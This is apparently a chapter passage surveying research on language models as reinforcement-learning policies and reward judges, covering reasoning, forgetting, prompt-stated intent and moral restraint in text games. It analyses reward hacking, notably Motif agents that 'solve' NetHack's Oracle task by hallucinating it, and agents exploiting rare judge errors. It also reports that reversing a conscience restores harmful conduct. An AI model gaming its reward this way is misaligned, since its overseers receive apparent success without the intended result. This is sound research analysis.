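GLAM, TWOSOME and LLaRP choose actions without writing any reasoning, so their results are evidence about generalisation only. Zhai, Bai and colleagues tested written reasoning directly in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model an image and asked it to describe the situation, think about what to do and then name an action. A program extracted the action, or picked a legal one at random if the text contained none. They used the environment's reward to train both the written reasoning and the choice of action.

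The reasoning is much longer than the action, which creates a problem for reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, the household game described earlier, the log-probability of the reasoning averaged −20.3 and that of the action −0.4. If training used the plain sum, the reasoning would make up 98% of it. Zhai and colleagues therefore used

$$\ln \pi(a) = \lambda \ln P(\text{reasoning}) + \ln P(\text{action} \mid \text{reasoning})$$

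with λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

The effect is easiest to see in PPO, which limits how far each update can change a probability. If an update makes each of 100 reasoning tokens 1% more likely, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, even if the action stays the same. With λ = 0.3, the factor is only 1.35.

Setting λ near 0 also reduced performance, probably because the reasoning text largely determined the action. In Blackjack, the action's log-probability was 0.0 after rounding, so the action was practically certain once the model had written its reasoning. Training that ignored the text would have had little left to change.

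When Zhai and colleagues removed the written reasoning, overall performance dropped significantly, both on their set of card and number tasks and on ALFWorld. This is good evidence that generating text before acting helps such an agent, but weaker evidence that the agent reasons better after training, because the text also describes the image and gives the model more computation before it chooses. Testing an agent that only described the image would show how much of the gain comes from perception, and testing one that wrote irrelevant text of the same length would show the effect of computation alone.

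### Can training teach tasks the model could not do?

More recent work trains agents over many turns on tasks such as coding, operating a phone and using software tools. It raises the harder question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2025 that favour the second answer for reasoning tasks without an environment. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models, helps to explain why. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a problem once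 in 2,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it in a group of 16.

Sampling more randomly doesn't necessarily help. For example, a phone agent might tap different points on the same button and reach the same screen each time.

Strategy-guided exploration instead varies the plan. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in ordinary language, then reasons and acts on it. The program samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the rest of the text, which makes less likely words more common. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2, for instance, changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. After a failure, the program sometimes shows the model its old strategy and prompts it to criticize that strategy and write a new one. After a success, it may prompt the model for a different strategy inspired by the one that worked. These reflections happen only during training.

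In the coding environment, the original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with strategy-guided exploration, the model solved 73% on a single attempt, more than the original solved across all its attempts. The best competing training method reached 64% on a single attempt. The competing methods included rewards for novel text and for unpredictable choices. Szot and colleagues also report gains in the other three environments, including a text version of LLaRP's household tasks, and on tasks that the agents had not trained on.

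Since 73% is above 69%, the trained model must have solved some problems that the original never solved in 2,048 attempts. This is evidence that training does more than make existing successes more frequent. But the gap is only 4 percentage points, and the original model might have solved more problems with more attempts. Reflection also let training use information from earlier failures, such as the output of failed tests, which the original model's independent attempts lacked. Giving the original model the same feedback without changing its weights would show how much of the new ability came from training.

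### Judging costs less knowledge than acting

Training a model to act can make it lose earlier knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In their 2024 study of language models as policies and sources of reward, Klissarov and colleagues compared forgetting in a model trained to judge behavior with forgetting in one trained to act. They used MetaWorld's task of sweeping an object into a hole, where rewards from PaliGemma's feedback had led to only 15% success. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of the task's images was 16.03, another sign that the scenes were unfamiliar to it.

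The researchers improved the judge, PaliGemma, by fine-tuning it on images with captions written by GPT-4o. A few passes over about 100 captioned images were enough to make the agent trained on its feedback much more successful. The judge's scores on four tests of image understanding fell only slightly overall, and its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, rose.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same model to imitate expert actions. The robot's movements have no names, so they replaced PaliGemma's rarest tokens with codes for movements. Any substantial gain in performance came with a severe loss of the model's earlier knowledge. They add that this fine-tuning may still be the better choice if only task performance matters.

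The comparison covers one task, and the two models learned from different kinds of data. Writing captions is close to what PaliGemma already did, while producing movement codes meant using old tokens with new meanings. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that every model fine-tuned to act forgets this much.

Tan and colleagues found much less forgetting when they used reinforcement learning and named actions in ordinary words. Training on the pancake task left LLaMA's scores on four language tests almost unchanged. After the television task, its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 0.33 to 0.30. Guessing would score 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model lost 3 of the 8 percentage points it had above chance, though Tan and colleagues don't consider this a significant loss.

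### Choices in order

A designer should first decide whether to start with supervised examples. In the experiments with GLAM and LLaRP, reinforcement learning did better than imitation for the same amount of experience, so examples aren't always necessary. But when rewards are sparse, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Running the untuned model for 200 episodes takes little compute and is a good check for this problem, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If it never succeeds, a small set of examples can teach it the action format and some working solutions. Easier versions of the task, or a reward for intermediate steps, may serve the same purpose.

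The next choice is how many weights to change. Carta and colleagues updated all the weights of a small model. For larger models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is usually a safer start. It keeps each adapted weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, this means training about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. TWOSOME trained 4.2 million parameters, about 0.06% of the size of LLaMA-7B, and ran each experiment on one graphics processor. Removing the added matrices restores the original model, so any forgetting is reversible. LLaRP keeps all of the language model's weights fixed, but its new output layer then has to learn how to turn the model's internal representation into actions.

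Another safeguard is to penalize the policy for drifting from the original model. Tan and colleagues suggest using the frozen LLaMA as the reference for this penalty but did not test it. The penalty has the same form as the one for action priors, so it has the same weakness when the model's expectations are wrong. Suppose the original model gives the wrong turn a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, while the right turn is worth 0.1 more. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty makes the right turn only 23% of the time, compared with 94% at β = 0.02. A designer who expects the environment to contradict common sense should start with a weak penalty or reduce it during training.

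PPO usually makes several passes over the same experience. Tan and colleagues found that this made their model unstable, so they used each batch once. They also recommend a lower learning rate for the language model than for the value network, which starts from random weights.

Forgetting is easier to catch during training than afterwards. The designer can test the model on a fixed set of general questions at regular intervals and compare its scores with both chance and its starting scores. Testing a few prompts with reworded goals and commands is also useful, because the model can succeed on the original wording while getting worse elsewhere. If the model writes its actions as free text, a rising share of illegal or badly formatted actions is another warning sign. When these measures worsen while the task reward is still rising, the designer can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue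 with a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty.

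## Stating human intent in the prompt

If the owner of an agent in the key-and-door puzzle wants it to close the door behind it, but the reward doesn't include this preference, the agent has no incentive to do so. Hu and Sadigh conveyed this kind of preference through an action prior. When a language model supplies the reward, the owner can state the preference in the model's prompt.

### From a sentence to behaviour

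With AI feedback, adding a sentence to the prompt changes some of the language model's choices between events. The reward network learns different scores from those choices, and PPO then trains the agent to earn high scores. This training can completely change the agent's behaviour even when the language model's judgements have changed only slightly.

Suppose a skilled agent in the key-and-door puzzle reaches the goal on its 20th action. Closing the door behind it would take five more actions: two turns, a toggle and two turns back. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 640 steps, this delay lowers the discounted task reward by 0.045, from 0.803 to 0.758.

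Without the owner's sentence, the language model picks the closed door in 50% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives both events the same score, so the best policy leaves the door open. If the sentence raises the share to 52%, the difference in scores becomes ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48), or 0.08. If the agent receives this difference once, for closing the door on its 17th action, the bonus is 0.068 after discounting. That is more than the loss of 0.045, so the best policy closes the door every time. At 51%, the discounted bonus would be only 0.034, so the best policy would still leave the door open.

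Designers usually rescale the learned reward, which moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it. Small differences in wording can therefore have large effects. On NetHack's Oracle task, Klissarov and colleagues got completely different behaviour from two prompts with nearly the same meaning, as the next section describes.

### The parts of a prompt

For the owner's wish, a prompt to the judging model might read:

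> An agent on a small grid has to reach a green square. A locked door is in the way, and the agent needs the key to open it. Reaching the square ends the episode. The owner wants the agent to reach the square and to close the door after going through. Closing the door matters more than saving a few steps. Do not prefer a description because it is longer or mentions more movement. For example, "went through and closed the door" is better than "went through and left the door open", because the owner wants the door closed. For each of the two descriptions below, write one sentence about what it shows. Then finish with "best: 1" or "best: 2". If neither is better, or the descriptions don't contain enough to decide, finish with "best: none".

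The prompt begins with facts about the environment, which matter more when the rules are unfamiliar to the model. The prompt in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) combined a task description, the user's objective, an account of the episode and a question about whether the episode met the objective. In the paper's simplest game, removing the task description raised the model's accuracy by 8 percentage points with one version of the prompt and lowered it by 4 with another. In Eldrow, the altered version of Wordle with unfamiliar rules, a few hints restored the model's judgement.

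The prompt then describes the wanted and unwanted behaviour. Ranking the owner's wishes helps, because closing the door and finishing quickly conflict in every episode. The warning about long descriptions addresses a bias that Llama 2 showed in NetHack, and it works like the list of common mistakes in prompts for reward code. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) separates the user's preferences from the task by telling the model that a programmer has already written the task reward, and that the model's job is to write an additional reward for those preferences.

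The example includes a reason because a label alone doesn't show which difference mattered. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from a prompt with a single example, the model's accuracy fell by about 32 points on average.

Letting the model answer "none" keeps it from guessing, and having it end its answer in a fixed format lets a program read the choice. In Motif, about 10% of pairs produced no usable answer. If those failures cluster around one kind of event, the reward network will learn little about it.

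### Rewarding a style of negotiation

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 to judge whether an episode met a user's objective. A program turned its "yes" or "no" into a reward of 1 or 0, which replaced the ordinary reward. They tested this in three settings:

- In the Ultimatum Game, another player offers the agent part of a sum of money. If the agent rejects the offer, both get nothing. One simulated user rejected anything below 30% of the total, another anything below 60%. The prompt contained either ten labelled examples or one example with an explanation, and never stated the rule.
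- The matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have two players and four possible outcomes. The prompt named a well-known aim, such as equal rewards or the highest total, and contained no examples.
- In DealOrNoDeal, the agent, Alice, negotiates with Bob over books, hats and balls that each of them values differently. The user wants Alice to negotiate in a particular style. The prompt contained three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation.

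The researchers also wrote an exact rule for each objective and used it only for evaluation. For example, a "competitive" Alice must end with more points than Bob, and a "stubborn" one must keep repeating the same proposal. The table shows how often the rewards and the trained agents agreed with these rules, averaged over the objectives and three runs.

| Task | Rewards from GPT-3 | Rewards from baseline | Agent trained with GPT-3 | Agent trained with baseline | Agent trained on the true rule |
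|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the baseline was GPT-3 without a stated aim. In the other two tasks, it was a small network trained on the same examples as GPT-3 but without the explanations, which it couldn't read. This network needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3 in DealOrNoDeal. In the Ultimatum Game, ten examples were enough, so GPT-3's advantage there was that it could learn from a single explained example.

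In the matrix games, the agents were more accurate than the rewards because an agent has to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 scored zero if it listed any wrong one. In DealOrNoDeal, training made errors worse. Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 lowered reward accuracy by 15 points and agent accuracy by 49.

The kind of error mattered too. For the "versatile" style, the small network's rewards were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but it answered "no" 96% of the time. The agent trained with it therefore had too few rewards to learn from, and did much worse than the agent trained with GPT-3. A designer who checks only the percentage of correct labels would miss this problem.

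Kwon and colleagues also varied the "stubborn" prompt. Accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 91% with synonyms such as "headstrong" and "obstinate", and 93% with different sample negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%, so people who write such prompts should probably spend most of their effort on the explanations.

In these figures, the researchers' rules stand in for the user's intent. In a pilot study, ten people used their own meanings instead. Each person chose a style, and some made up their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They then picked three sample negotiations, said whether Alice had shown the style and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with yes and no swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent's match to their style at 3.72 and the second's at 1.56.

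The ratings are good evidence that the examples moved behaviour in the intended direction. They don't show how far, because nobody rated an agent with no particular style, which might have scored somewhere in between.

### Steering an agent in NetHack

Motif rewards the agent for messages that appear during play, so a change to its prompt can affect the agent throughout the game. A single yes-or-no signal at the end of an episode would help little in a game as long as NetHack.

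Klissarov and colleagues trained a good agent with a prompt that gave no hints about good play (the "zero-knowledge" prompt) and a better one by adding a sentence of hints. They measured success by in-game score, so the experiment shows that Llama 2's default judgments of good play were close to what the score rewards, but not that the model could infer a less common aim.

To test steering more directly, they replaced that sentence with one of three instructions. The model relabelled the same pairs each time, so any change in the labels came from the wording. The table compares the resulting agents with one trained on the zero-knowledge prompt, over five runs.

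| Instruction | Measure | Increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect gold; never favour fighting or going down | Gold collected | 106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down; never favour fighting or collecting gold | Dungeon level reached | 17% | 9% to 26% |
| Fight; never favour collecting gold or going down | Monsters killed | 150% | 140% to 161% |

The instruction to go down had a much weaker effect. None of the ten messages whose rank it raised most were about stairs. They included "You can see again", a message about swapping places with a kitten and a note about the full moon. Messages about descending may already have ranked high without the instruction, leaving little room to raise them. An agent that avoids fighting may also be too weak to survive on deeper levels.

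The comparison covers only what each instruction encouraged. It doesn't report whether the gold collector fought less or the fighter left gold alone, although the prompts included both prohibitions. Motif's reward is also poorly suited to prohibitions, because its threshold allows it to withhold reward for a forbidden event but not to penalize it.

### Comments on a robot's gait

People often find it easier to criticise behaviour than to describe it in advance. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues used such criticism to teach a simulated humanoid to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comments replaced the numerical summary of training.

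At one point the robot was hopping forward on one foot, and the person requested a reward for upright running. GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally:

$$|x_1 + x_2 - 1|$$

where x₁ and x₂ are two joint positions that the code treats as the legs. The penalty is 0 when both are 0.5, but also when one is 1 and the other is 0, so it doesn't measure equal use. The same revision dropped an earlier penalty for crouching. The person noticed and told GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that non-experts could write them, but spotting the missing penalty meant following changes to the code as well as watching the robot.

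Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared two videos, shown in random order, of the robot trained through comments and the robot trained with the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained through comments, although it ran a little more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

This study measured intent by which video the students preferred. The automatic search had selected rewards for forward speed, so the robot in the less popular video was better by that measure. Because the students had not written the comments themselves, their preference suggests that the comments expressed a widely shared idea of good running. But the students compared only one pair of videos of one robot, and the result is little evidence about wishes on which people disagree.

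### Inferring the intent from demonstrations

A person can also demonstrate what they want and have a language model describe it in words. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used this approach to help robot arms work with unfamiliar objects.

Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush in a backpack. The robot learns a reward from the demonstration, and this reward is a weighted sum of features such as how close the paintbrush is to the backpack. If the next scene contains modelling clay instead, the learned reward has no weight for clay. GIFT deals with this in three steps, all using GPT-4o:

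1. The model compares the person's demonstrations with reference movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It proposes three possible motives in order of likelihood, for example "pack art supplies". The prompt tells it to name categories instead of particular objects, and includes examples of answers that are too vague.
2. It turns the motives into questions that group the objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
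3. It matches each new object to a familiar one that plays the same role, or marks it as a "distractor".

The program then scores a new movement ξ′ with the old reward:

$$\tilde R(\xi') = R(f(\xi'))$$

where f swaps each new object for its familiar counterpart. For scoring, the clay becomes a paintbrush, so moving it to the backpack earns reward without any retraining.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The intents included keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects and storing valuables in a drawer. The main measure was how often the reward was higher for the preferred of two movements. GIFT did about 7% better than the next best method on the two simpler tasks and about 20% better on packing and storing. The other methods matched objects by the similarity of their images or descriptions, or had GPT-4o match them without an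 inferred intent. Similarity can mislead, because a toothbrush resembles a paintbrush in its description and a broomstick resembles one in images. Without the intent, GPT-4o often treated relevant objects as distractors.

In tests on a real robot arm, GIFT's reward favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone over handling unrelated objects. The robot chose among a small set of ready-made movements, so the tests measure the quality of the reward more than the robot's ability to learn new movements.

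The researchers set all the intents and used them to decide which movements counted as preferred. They also measured the embedding similarity between GPT-4o's wording and their own, and found it closer to theirs than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" was. This check is weak because two sentences can be similar overall and still differ on the point that matters. The choice of movements is stronger evidence that the model recovered the intent, but it doesn't show how GIFT would handle people who are unclear about their own reasons.

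### What a prompt leaves unsaid

An agent can meet its stated objective and still produce a result its user doesn't want. In one of Kwon and colleagues' sample negotiations, a "versatile" Alice varied her proposals as the style required, but she gave up a hat worth 7 points to her and settled for 2 points, while Bob got 7. A "stubborn" Alice kept repeating a proposal until the talks failed and both got nothing. The styles did not mention getting a good deal, and the reward for following them had replaced the reward for getting one.

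Motif's instruction to fight did not specify an opponent. Messages about harming the player's pet ranked near the bottom under the ordinary prompt, but the message that appears when a player is about to attack their little dog was among those that rose most under the fighting prompt. Messages about being bitten by a rat or a jackal also rose, since that is combat too.

A language model fills such gaps with its own expectations, which helps when the user wants what most people want but causes problems when the wish is unusual. An owner who wants the door left open for fresh air has to say so clearly, because a model that associates locked doors with security may favour closing it.

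Demonstrations can also leave the intent unclear. Packing a paintbrush could mean "pack art supplies" or "pack painting supplies", and only the first would include modelling clay. Amin and colleagues note that GPT-4o varies unpredictably in how general an intent it infers. GIFT does not estimate its confidence or abstain when uncertain, though they suggest that a later version could ask the user questions.

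Experiments can understate the problem if researchers write the prompt from a reward function they already know, because a person without one would be more likely to leave something out. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model labels preferences according to a written objective that the researchers based on the true reward. This usually produced a reward closer to the true one than prompting a model for the reward directly, but required many more model queries. The exception was a traffic task whose description the paper calls "realistic".

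Designers can find some of the gaps before training by writing pairs of events that differ in one way the prompt doesn't mention. For the door, one pair might compare leaving the key in the doorway with carrying it to the goal. Another might compare closing the door but running out of time with leaving it open and finishing. The owner and the language model label the pairs separately. If they disagree, the prompt needs another sentence. If the owner has no preference, the prompt can stay as it is. This method only finds gaps that somebody thinks of, so the owner also needs to watch the agent after a short training run, as in Eureka, where the comment about hopping came only after the robot had learned to hop.

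## Checking whether the agent does what people wanted

An agent trained on a language model's judgements may behave as people want, but this depends on several training steps. Developers train the language model on human writing and fine-tune it on human preferences, so its judgements should reflect human wishes. A reward network learns to copy those judgements, and the agent learns from the network. If each step works, the agent inherits the language model's alignment, meaning its fit with what people want.

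Some evidence from NetHack supports this. The player starts with a pet that helps to kill monsters, but the player earns points for killing the pet and can then also earn points for monsters it would have killed. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the in-game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained only on Llama 2's preferences did so 33.4% of the time and still reached a higher score.

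This doesn't show that Motif's agents learned to protect the pet. The score gave the other agents a reason to kill it, and Motif's reward removed that reason. Motif's reward also can't penalise an event, so harming the pet brought no penalty. Comparing Motif with an agent that received the same reward for every message would show how much of the drop came from Llama's judgement. The 33.4% also has a spread of ±25 points, so the behaviour varied widely.

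### Where the language model's judgement can get lost

The caption is the first place where information about what the agent did can be lost. Motif's reward network receives only the game's text message, without the map or the player's condition. In the key-and-door puzzle, suppose the owner wants the agent to close the door behind it, but the caption says only "closed the door". Closing the door after going through takes five extra actions. The agent could open the door, close it to earn the bonus, open it again and walk through, which takes only two extra actions. The agent will then learn to leave the door open, even if the language model judges every caption correctly.

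The reward network can also wrongly score captions that the language model never labelled. Motif's network processes messages letter by letter, and a message about killing a pet looks much like "You kill the newt!", one of the highest-ranked messages. This may be one reason some of Motif's agents still killed their pets. The risk grows as the agent moves beyond the labelled examples, as in the 2024 NetHack experiments by Klissarov and colleagues.

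Training can make a judge's rare errors common. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one useless behaviour in 1,000. A person who checks 200 judgements has an 82% chance of finding no such error. An agent that tries a million varied behaviours will find about 1,000 of them, and if any earns more reward than doing the task as intended, reinforcement learning will make it more frequent. The agent that walked in circles to collect a bonus for forward steps is an example of the same process with a reward written as code.

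Designers can make a reward harder to exploit by basing it on something the agent doesn't directly control. Dupty and colleagues penalise an agent for receiving an observation it has already had in the same episode. They point out that the agent controls its actions but not the text of the observation, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. But that state may not be useful, and an agent can also reach a state in which its observations are false, as Motif's agent did.

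### Motif's Oracle case

Agents trained on Motif's combined reward solved the Oracle task about 30% of the time, but not in the intended way. When Klissarov and colleagues inspected the agents' play, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level, although the real Oracle lives below the fifth. They had learned the following routine:

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
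2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first. Hallucination changes how monsters look, so this one might appear as a yeti.
4. If the agent survives and is still hallucinating, the monster eventually appears as the Oracle. The environment checks only whether a nearby character looks like the Oracle, so it counts the task as solved.

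Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this routine. Agents learned the skills it requires, such as staying alive and killing monsters, from Motif's reward. Messages offering the player a corpse to eat also ranked among the highest, so the reward may have encouraged the eating too.

Once an agent had stumbled on the trick, the task reward gave it a strong incentive to repeat it. The researchers multiplied the task reward of 50 by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1. Before discounting, a success therefore added 500, even if the Oracle was hallucinated. That was 5,000 times the 0.1 added by a new message that scored one standard deviation above average.

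Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where rewards that lead to aligned behaviour separately lead to misaligned behaviour together. The term fits Motif's reward better than the task reward, because the task's test for success was faulty from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone looked harmless because they never succeeded, but adding Motif's reward made the agent capable enough to exploit the fault. Testing each reward separately can therefore miss a problem that appears in combination.

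The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a reworded prompt of very similar meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task, where many styles of play can succeed. This kind of alignment is fragile, because a designer could not have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

The researchers then changed the test to count a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained with the combined reward still solved the task, though less often. Those trained with Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. Motif's knowledge was therefore useful for the intended task, and fixing the success test was a more direct remedy than searching for a better prompt.

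A larger judge does not necessarily prevent such tricks. Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded at the Oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the smaller versions. If most of those successes were hallucinated, as in the main experiment, the larger judge made the trick more common.

### Restraining agents in text games

While an agent pursues the task reward, a language model can also restrain it by marking actions that people would consider wrong. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code, labelling morally relevant events and rating the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3. The researchers kept these labels for evaluation, so restraining an agent required another source of moral knowledge.

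The games' rewards are a poor guide to good conduct. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. In one game, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way.

The agent used GPT-2 to propose actions and learned Q-values to choose among them. A second language model, RoBERTa, had learned from examples of everyday moral judgement. It read each proposed action as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral it was. The program then changed the action's value to

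$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \quad \text{if the immorality score exceeds a threshold}$$

and left all other values alone. Subtracting 10 works almost as a ban. The researchers compared this with a penalty of 0.5 in the reward, and tried both methods with the students' labels in place of RoBERTa's scores. Harm in the table is the total severity of harmful acts per episode.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
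|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower action values, RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lower action values, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Restraining the agent with RoBERTa reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction and less harm in 23 games, but its table shows 39% and 22 games. The 64% figure probably comes from dividing the drop in harm, from 3.13 to 1.90, by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65%.

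Lowering the action values removed nearly all harm when the students' labels were used, so most of the harm that remained with RoBERTa came from the model's mistakes. RoBERTa scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and it classified each action without information about the surrounding situation. A penalty in the reward can reflect an act's consequences, but the agent has to experience the penalty before it learns to avoid the act. The agent can also accept a loss of 0.5 if the act leads to a larger reward.

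The small loss of progress is weak evidence about capable agents, because none of the agents tested completed as much as 4% of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs contained few unnecessary immoral actions but still scored 14.12 for harm. Finishing the games evidently requires some harmful acts, so a strict ban would eventually stop a skilled player.

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, shows this conflict more clearly. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which annotators marked acts such as deception, killing and seeking power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the benchmark's test games. In the table, points are a percentage of the available total, and the other columns are scaled so that a randomly acting agent scores 100.

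| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| The same, with a conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Restrained only after training, at half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B, no training on the games | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |

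Training on points alone made the agent much more harmful than random play. Applying the conscience during training, which lowers the values of acts that a language model marks as harmful, removed about 91% of the violations in excess of random play and kept 89% of the extra points. Mujtaba and colleagues instead adjust an agent that has already been trained. Their method removed all of the excess violations but kept only about 20% of the extra points. They describe their approach as better aligned, and it needs no retraining, but the agent loses most of its usefulness because it scores little more than a random one.

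The way the method combines probabilities probably explains much of that loss. It averages the agent's policy with a second distribution that favours harmless actions:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{harmless}}(a)$$

Suppose four actions are equally harmless and the agent is certain that one of them is best. The second distribution gives each action 25%, so at α = 0.5 the agent picks the best one only 62.5% of the time. If a goal requires ten such choices in a row, the agent reaches it less than 1% of the time, even though none of the choices raises a moral question. The action-prior formula avoids this because it multiplies probabilities, and multiplying every action's probability by the same number leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

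A fall in one kind of harm can also hide a rise in another. Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent against one kind of act at a time and found that less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying. They suggest that the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to killing. The ethical prompt had a similar but smaller effect on Llama 2, lowering its violations overall while deception hardly changed and spying rose from 105 to 112.

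The researchers also reversed the direction of the steering in agents trained with the conscience. Violations involving killing, deception and intended harm then came close to the level of the agent trained on points alone. A designer who relies on a restraint therefore has to control who can change it.

### Moral rewards for language-model agents

Even a correctly stated reward can teach a narrower rule than the designer intended. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on moral rewards they wrote themselves. The model repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

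The researchers compared four rewards:

- the agent's own points
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise (the "deontological" reward, based on a norm)
- both players' points added together (the "utilitarian" reward)
- the agent's own points combined with the penalty

In a single round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better immediate choice after the other player has cooperated, and a penalty of 3 is well above that. Agents with the combined reward learned to respect the norm while still pursuing points. Agents that had first learned to play selfishly could also partly unlearn this. At test time, they played much like agents trained on moral rewards from the start.

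The agents then played four other games with new names for the actions. The deontological agents almost always kept to the norm. The utilitarian agents cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defecting would have raised the players' combined total. They had trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, so nothing in training distinguished cooperating from maximising the total. Behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, which suggests that the agents had partly learned to produce a particular word.

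*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. The utilitarian agent would get 0 points in every round against a player who always defects. Agents trained on the deontological norm, which permits retaliation, mostly defected after the other player had defected.

The newer *MoralReason* (2025) reports broader but still limited transfer. Reinforcement learning raised a model's agreement with utilitarian reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.21 to 0.96, and with deontological reasoning from 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics was harder to teach. These scores measure answers to dilemmas, which are weaker evidence than conduct over a whole game.

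*Pedagogical Games* comes closer to testing what a model does. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on public goods games, where several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, not after two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the training environment also had to suit the model's ability. So a designer can't assume that a value learned in one game will carry over to the real task.

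### Measuring agreement between a reward and people

Designers can compare a reward with human preferences before training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks some episodes, a program ranks the same episodes by their discounted return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

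$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Consider the owner who wants the door closed, with the discounted returns calculated earlier for a skilled agent:

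| Episode | Owner's rank | Task reward | Task reward with a bonus for closing the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal and closes the door | 1 | 0.758 | 0.826 |
| Reaches the goal and leaves the door open | 2 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Opens the door but runs out of time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks in circles | 4 | 0 | 0 |

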